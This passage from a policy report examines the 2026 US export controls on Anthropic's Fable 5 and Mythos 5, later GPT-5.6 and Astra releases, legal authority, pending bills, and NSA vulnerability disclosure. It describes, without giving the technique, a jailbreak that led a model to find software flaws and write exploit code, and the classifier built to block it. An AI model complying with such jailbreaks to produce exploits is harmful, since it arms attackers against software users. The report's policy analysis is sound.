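| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The finding was too narrow to justify a recall |
| Use by a Chinese-linked group | Suspected, according to Semafor | The White House did not raise Chinese access |

The last point would matter most to the military-intelligence concern, but it is the least well supported. Semafor relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what evidence the government had.

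The public evidence about what the jailbreak unlocked favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have got the same help from a Chinese model.

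However, Anthropic did not say how many attempts the weaker models needed. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers asked for. A weaker model may repeat an easy demonstration but still be far behind Fable 5 on a hard target, so officials had some reason to ask what else the technique could unlock. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Fable 5's unique hacking abilities. But the company's first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and it did not disclose the exploit code until 30 June.

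On Sunday 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. More than 80 people, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed their open letter that day. Two days later, AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) put the number above 100. The signers argued that the jailbreak only allowed a security check of code, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

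Anthropic could hardly agree with that last claim, because it had launched Mythos 5 as the world's strongest hacking model. It argued that the jailbreak did not give access to those abilities. If the signers are right, the government had little reason to single out these two models. The case for the order is different if Anthropic is right about the model's strength, because it then depended on how close someone was to a better jailbreak, which nobody could have known on 12 June.

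Officials were also unhappy with how Anthropic behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and would have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic may have been right about the jailbreak but still handled Friday's calls badly. Both accounts of that day could be partly true if officials spent the morning discussing the jailbreak and didn't mention national security until 1 p.m.

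### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. Two days later, Herrera and Nolan write, Politico reported a more modest plan under which the two sides would restore access and jointly work out how to judge whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

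The government first eased restrictions on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to named organisations without a licence. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not extend these exemptions to Fable 5.

Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it is much harder to misuse for hacking. That would make more sense if officials were mainly worried about diversion, because they could vet a short list of organisations but not hundreds of millions of users. The administration gave no reason for keeping Fable 5 blocked, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

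Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The new classifier may not have kept much from attackers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. This is reasonable if the information was never dangerous, as Anthropic maintains. But if officials were right about the danger, blocking one way of getting the information from one model did little to reduce it.

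On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how Anthropic releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. He reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The possibility of renewed controls gives Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate on its next models, one that Executive Order 14409 does not itself create.

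Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
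- how easily other people could obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. It might score higher on the last, because Amazon's researchers found it within about two days of the launch.

### Who had assessed the risk?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the rules did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter (which tells one company that it needs a licence) without their formal agreement. Other parts of the government were still involved informally, as Bessent's calls show.

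Kessler said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly even of the old safeguards. CAISI may have been more worried about the underlying model than its safeguards, or it may have tested the old safeguards only after the order. An assessment written before 12 June would show what the department knew when it acted.

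### GPT-5.6

An administration official told Axios in June that no other model on the market was as dangerous as Mythos, and that any model that reached its level would have to go through the government. Within two weeks, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office applied this policy to OpenAI, asking it to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

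OpenAI's tests partly support that description. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the browser-hacking test ExploitBench. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol found bugs and components of exploits in Chromium and Firefox without building a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below its top level, "Critical".

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, since before the order against Anthropic. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI released it to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies' participation, and that OpenAI had not expected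 officials to approve each customer.

OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought they were the surest way to a wider release within weeks. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and the people who defend computer networks. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*.

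CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected the term, saying "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The official was right about the wording of the executive order, but OpenAI had good reason to wait for an answer because Anthropic had just lost two products in one evening.

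GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July. Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI made many changes during the talks, which suggests that officials had raised specific concerns.

The agencies had not yet written the August framework, but the release of GPT-5.6 followed much the same sequence as the one in the executive order. The government had the model for about a month, selected partners had it for 13 days, and then the public got it. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and complained of an almost complete moratorium on new releases. The moratorium was short-lived, but his criticism of the standards is harder to dismiss, because there was no published test to show why only about 20 companies could safely use the model on 26 June and the whole public could on 9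 July.

### Releases from September to December

OpenAI's own safety policy delayed its next major model, Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. It slowed development, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level.

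GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. Selected organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. OpenAI later restricted GPT-6.2 Astra in a similar way.

Anthropic continued to release each model in two versions. It launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research apply to the company's verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

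In their announcements, the developers therefore say that they manage access to the riskiest abilities themselves, whereas in June officials had approved the first users of both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. The government may still have been closely involved. Astra was an obvious candidate for review under the August framework, and the 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the launch would have covered most of a 30-day review. But the framework is secret, so it is unclear from the launch dates whether officials tested Astra or asked for changes.

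### What the review caught and missed

Either the testers who examined Fable 5 before its launch missed Amazon's technique, or they found something similar and considered it acceptable. One of them, the British institute, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which was potentially a bigger problem. Anthropic launched the model despite that finding, and the US government then forced it off the market over a narrower one. More testing would not have resolved this inconsistency, because developers and officials had not agreed on which findings should stop a release.

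Tests of the model also could not measure the diversion risk that Lutnick cited, which was that Mythos 5 might reach a foreign intelligence service through a customer. To judge that risk, officials had to know who the customers were and how well they controlled access. The dispute over the 50 added organisations shows that the government was still learning this after it had approved the original list.

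The government acted much faster when it restricted a model than when it restored one.

| Decision | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's warning, 11 June | Lutnick's letter, 12 June | About a day |
| Let named partners use Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| Lift the controls on both models | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Open GPT-5.6 to the public | Limited preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July | 13 days |
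| Release GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's own delay) | First warning, 7 August | First release, 3 September | 27 days |

Lutnick could impose the controls with a single letter, without the formal agreement of other departments. Before he lifted them, Anthropic had to build a new safeguard, CAISI had to test it, and the two sides had to negotiate commitments about future models. For GPT-5.6, much of this work took place before the general release, so the public waited 13 days for a new product but did not lose access to one they were already using.

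## Can the government legally hold a model back, and is the review voluntary?

Executive Order 14409 does not let anyone in government block a model's release. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it relied on export law, which it interpreted in a way BIS had never tried. The department probably can control the export of a model's weights. Its claim to control which foreigners may type questions into a chatbot is much weaker, and no court has ruled on it. Developers can legally refuse the review, but since June they have had reason to worry about what might happen if they do.

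### No statute behind the order

A president can direct federal agencies, but needs a law passed by Congress to make private companies get permission before they sell something. In 2023, Biden cited the Defense Production Act when he required reports from developers. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that Trump cited no statute in the June order, and predicts that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible legal basis. If so, Trump gave up very little by promising in section 3 of the order not to create a permit system.

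The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls it "anybody's guess" what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, or while they still disagree with the developer about a fix. To hold the model back, officials would have to persuade the company or find authority in another law.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence for any export of the two models. That requirement is lawful only if the export rules cover the models and letting a foreigner use one counts as exporting it.

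The rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not say which items people supposedly needed Fable or Mythos to develop or use. The Biden administration had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule. Section 744.22 (the military-intelligence rule) does not require an item to be on the list, because it applies to anything subject to the export regulations.

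Access to a model is harder for the government to restrict. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the answer is sent to France while the model stays on a server. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, but controlling the weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers the company might need to fix a security problem.

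For foreigners inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, an employee who works directly with the weights probably receives a release. A customer sees no weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

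BIS also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Businesses have relied widely on these opinions. BIS can change its position, but all three opinions were still on its website after Lutnick's letter.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the letter infer that BIS lacks this power now, since otherwise Congress would not need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and only one chamber has passed this one.

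The treatment of ordinary programs also weakens the government's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, so a company can give a foreign engineer in California a complete working program as object code without making a deemed export. It would be odd if the company needed a licence to let the same engineer use a program that it kept on its own server. This comparison helps customers overseas less, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Their better argument is that Anthropic never sent them the model in any form.

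Anthropic might also have used an exception for published software in section 734.7, an option Harvard Law Review considers plausible. Fable 5 was widely available, with hundreds of millions of users. But they could use the model without getting a copy, and software that nobody can obtain is not published in the usual sense. The government would have trouble arguing this, though, because if using Fable counts as receiving the model, as Lutnick assumed in his letter, then Anthropic had arguably published it to anyone who signed up. The exception would be of little help for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

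### A rule for listed countries, applied to everyone

Even if access is an export, section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses in a short list of countries. But Lutnick applied it to everyone in the world who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and to companies incorporated abroad. Mayer Brown accepts that the military-intelligence risk has some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

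The government can reply that a diversion rule has to cover innocent customers, because an item can reach the GRU through a Canadian firm. Anthropic also could not check nationality in real time, so a bar limited to Chinese and Russian users might have been easy to evade. But section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence for "specific" exports that carry an unacceptable risk, and every use by every foreigner hardly seems specific. The order also shut out a great many harmless people without closing a simple route to the misuse it was meant to prevent. The R Street Institute notes that an American could still have used the models and forwarded the answers to anyone.

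Lutnick's second legal ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), suits a worldwide order better because it isn't limited to the countries in section 744.22. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One example the statute gives of an interim control is the kind of notice Lutnick sent, which tells someone that they need a licence.

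However, this provision also covers only exports and transfers, so it leaves open whether using a model counts as either. It applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. Kessler's admission that there had been no interagency review before the Anthropic order could therefore have hurt the government in court, unless it could show that an earlier process had already identified models like these.

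### The government's better arguments

Commerce could argue that access to a model lets foreign companies copy it slowly, through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat the release of object code as a deemed export. A distillation campaign can involve millions of exchanges, whereas a hospital in Leeds might send a few thousand, so distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use but a poor reason to cut off the hospital.

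Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raises a more promising theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answer. Suppose Mythos 5 writes a working exploit for a user in another country. The exploit may be information needed to use hacking tools that the export rules already cover, and it has plainly left the United States. Under this theory, the government would not have to show that access reveals the model itself.

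This theory doesn't fit the order Lutnick issued. He restricted the models by name, not any category of answer, and nearly everything Fable 5 produces is unrelated to hacking. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has asked for yet is only "potential access". The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were so unreliable that cutting off every foreigner was the only safe way to stop the dangerous answers. That argument depends on the facts, and on the public evidence, the June jailbreak produced nothing that weaker models could not. The theory would better support a narrower order, such as one requiring a licence to give foreign users working exploits.

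Commerce's strongest argument would probably have been that the courts should not review its decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting arbitrarily or without public consultation. A challenger can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about foreign intelligence services.

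Two rulings in a separate dispute suggest how a court might treat a challenge to the June export order. The Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military use of its models. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the label as unconstitutional and wrote that an empty appeal to national security "is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided that the department was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. Neither case was about exports, but a challenge to the June order would probably also have depended on how far the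 judges trusted the official explanation and whether they saw signs of retaliation. One possible sign was that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called it "novel and uncertain". The second view is more convincing because the order as written depended on several doubtful readings at once, though a court might well have upheld controls on the weights or on specified hacking outputs.

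Other laws would not have been an easy substitute. Sanctions law comes closer to covering access to models, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind those sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models with certain technical abilities in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know which models were controlled, but BIS would still have to show that using a model remotely is an export.

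### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer brought the first lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive vacated, according to The Next Web (2026).

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Legion disputed that remote access to a model is a release of technology, and argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

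The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case after regaining access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, and if Lutnick restored the controls for another 18 days, they could again end before a ruling.

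### Licensing in all but name?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The think tank says officials now set the standards for the most powerful models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public can have them. Its main example is the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly. The Center sees the export order as an implicit threat to every developer that comes next.

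Groups with quite different politics agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its biggest complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements, so a company cannot find out what it must do to release a model as capable as Mythos. R Street calls the June directive the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process than the voluntary framework. The three groups agree on the problem more than the solution. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write firm rules for frontier models, while R Street mainly objects to the government obstructing American companies.

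When a product needs a licence, releasing it without permission is normally illegal. It wasn't illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 without permission, nor would it be illegal for a developer to skip the August framework today. So the critics' case depends on whether companies cooperate out of fear. There is some evidence that they do, since the Brennan Center also thinks developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation. But OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the order against Anthropic, so fear of that order cannot explain all of its cooperation. An OpenAI executive also told Politico that the company planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations.

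Just Security suggests that this enthusiasm may be self-interested. The leading developers helped design the framework and have a say in who becomes a trusted partner, so the process could protect their position against smaller rivals. Companies that stand to benefit in this way would join without being threatened.

The review could also become hard to refuse, even if no one intends that. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" once most of an industry has joined. If criminals used an unreviewed model to shut down a hospital, for example, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had skipped a review that its competitors accepted.

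The restrictions on both companies' models ended within weeks, and the administration's defenders can argue that a government that wanted a permanent licensing system would presumably have kept them. But Anthropic had to agree to coordinate future launches with the government, as Steptoe notes, so its cooperation is somewhat less voluntary than the text of the executive order suggests.

They can also defend the speed of the June order. David Sacks said the jailbreak turned Fable into something like a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic would not fix it. If that had been accurate, waiting months for a new regulation would have been absurd, since attackers can use a new exploit within hours. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

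This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but not for using one without published criteria. It also applies less well to GPT-5.6, which was not yet on sale. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that anything like this has happened, but under the current arrangement the public might not find out if it did.

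"Licensing" fairly describes how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and early July. It is harder to say whether the word also describes the releases since September, because the government's role in them is not public.

### Meta's position

Meta was the last large American developer without a testing agreement with CAISI. Officials were pressing it to sign, according to a New York Times report summarised by Quartz (2026) on 24 June. A Meta spokesperson said the company was still working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". No signature has been publicly reported since, but Meta attended the White House meeting on the August framework, and the AI Now Institute lists it among the companies taking part in that process.

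Meta's case gives limited support to both sides. It released its Muse Spark model in April without an agreement and suffered no known penalty, so companies could refuse, at least before June. But officials do not usually pressure a company to volunteer, and Meta gave its encouraging answer less than two weeks after Anthropic was forced to withdraw its models. Meta had less reason to fear an early review of Muse Spark than of its older Llama models, because it kept Muse Spark proprietary and could still withdraw it.

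### What could replace the current arrangement

A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June order had no published outside assessment and little protection of that kind, so Amodei could consistently support the power and object to how Lutnick used it.

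Among the bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises the definition of catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

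According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer could challenge such an order by asking for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then going to the federal district court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed could have to pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

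Commerce would have struggled to meet this test with the jailbreak that Amazon found, because weaker models could write the same exploit code. But the bill might not have stopped Lutnick. The bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", and Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to military intelligence. A future Secretary could argue that export controls can still be used on that ground, without the bill's hearing or burden of proof. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would include export controls.

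Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to have the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of computing power, and the fine for defying an emergency shutdown order could reach $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

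Accounts differ on what would trigger the powers in the kill switch bill, which affects whether those powers could be used before a model's release. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, which might include an unreleased model. Tom's Hardware describes a power to act when a deployed model "causes" such harm, which would be too late to hold the model back.

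The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in early June, relies more on disclosure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large developers would publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and a transparency report by the launch of each new frontier model. Auditors licensed by CAISI would look for critical safety incidents, and each violation would cost $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The developer would still decide when to release a model, but outsiders could see its reasons. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has been one of its most contested provisions.

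| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | The government, after a third-party assessment | Unacceptable risks | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | Proposal, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security Secretary, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Catastrophic harm | Not reported | Introduced 23 July |
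| Great American AI Act | Developers, with outside audits | Thresholds in the developer's published framework | Not reported | Discussion draft |

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action. No vote on either bill has been reported since then. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

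## Should agencies that use AI for defence and intelligence also judge it?

The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, but the NSA also hacks foreign networks and has its own uses for such models. It was reportedly already using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the executive order. Officials justified the June restrictions by citing the risk that foreign intelligence services would misuse the models. American agencies could misuse them too, by hoarding the software flaws a model finds or by monitoring the public on a new scale. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a pre-release review for either purpose, but the reviews are secret, so outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had.

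### Two jobs at the NSA

The NSA defends military and other national security networks, and it collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into other countries' systems. These two jobs can conflict over a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. The NSA's defenders want the maker to fix it, but its hackers may want to keep it secret because a patch would also protect their targets. A foreign ministry and an American hospital often run the same software, so the government can't have the flaw fixed for only one of them.

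Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that the United States was one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. They add that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the maker.

Keeping a software flaw secret can harm the public. For years the NSA used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool in April 2017, and a month later other hackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

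Early access to a frontier model helps with both of the NSA's jobs. When reviewers have a model search current software for flaws, it can find ones that nobody has fixed, and there could be many. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 1,587 serious flaws that proved genuine, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Anthropic reported an estimated 530 of these to the software's maintainers, who had patched only 75 by 22 May. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. An agency running the same model on the same public code could probably have found many of the unpatched flaws itself.

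AI may also deprive the NSA of some of the software flaws it already has. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery of flaws could reduce the stock available to government hackers. The NSA could therefore benefit if a strong model were released late. Delay would also keep the model from foreign intelligence services, which is a legitimate aim of the review, so outsiders could not tell which reason had decided the matter.

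However, keeping a flaw secret is riskier once other countries can find it too. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to flaw-finding AI tools in both the United States and China. If a Chinese service is likely to find the same flaw next month, the NSA has more reason to get it patched.

### Disclose the flaw or keep it?

The government weighs agencies' competing interests, or "equities", through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that discovers a previously unknown software flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw, and compares these risks with the flaw's value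 for intelligence or law enforcement. The default is to tell the software's maker unless there is an overriding reason not to, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The NSA is the board's secretariat, although it often has the most to lose from disclosure.

No public document specifies whether this process covers flaws that officials find during a pre-release review. The charter's general wording suggests that it does, since NSA employees who find a flaw using a borrowed model have still discovered it. But under the charter, agreements with outside parties, such as nondisclosure agreements, can also limit what the government discloses. The executive order calls for conditions on how officials use and disclose what they get from a developer. Those conditions might bar the NSA from using the model for its own hacking, or give it a reason to withhold what it found.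 Their effect depends on the text of the August framework, which remains secret.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes standard rules for reporting flaws, argues that the order leaves a gap because it provides for assessing models but sets out no way to disclose the findings. Reviewers don't have to report flaws to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse either. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for the clearinghouse were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

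The existing process may also be too slow for AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in the 2023 budget year. Anthropic's scan found about 40 times as many confirmed serious flaws. Healey and Daniel argue that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because many more will soon be found.

A fairly simple change would require reviewers to report every flaw they find during a review to the software's maker. The NSA would lose some potential hacking tools, but AI developers would have less reason to fear that lending the agency a model would help it attack their customers. Reviewers would still have to report the most dangerous flaws first, because software maintainers are already overwhelmed.

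### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave them until 3 October to update their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

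The memorandum also required the NSA to help write standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, and to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft and distillation. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. People who do this work will become better reviewers, but they will also want the companies' best models for their own agencies. A company may also hope that a good deal for the military will make its next review easier. Trump did not require the agencies to separate the staff who review a model from those who want to use it.

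Trump's memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes their leaders responsible for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy group, calls this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It has a point, because the memorandum mostly restates duties that agencies already had and provides no outside check on compliance. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

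Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can, without government approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing, so an agency could drop a company as a supplier and keep evaluating its models.

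### Anthropic's two restrictions

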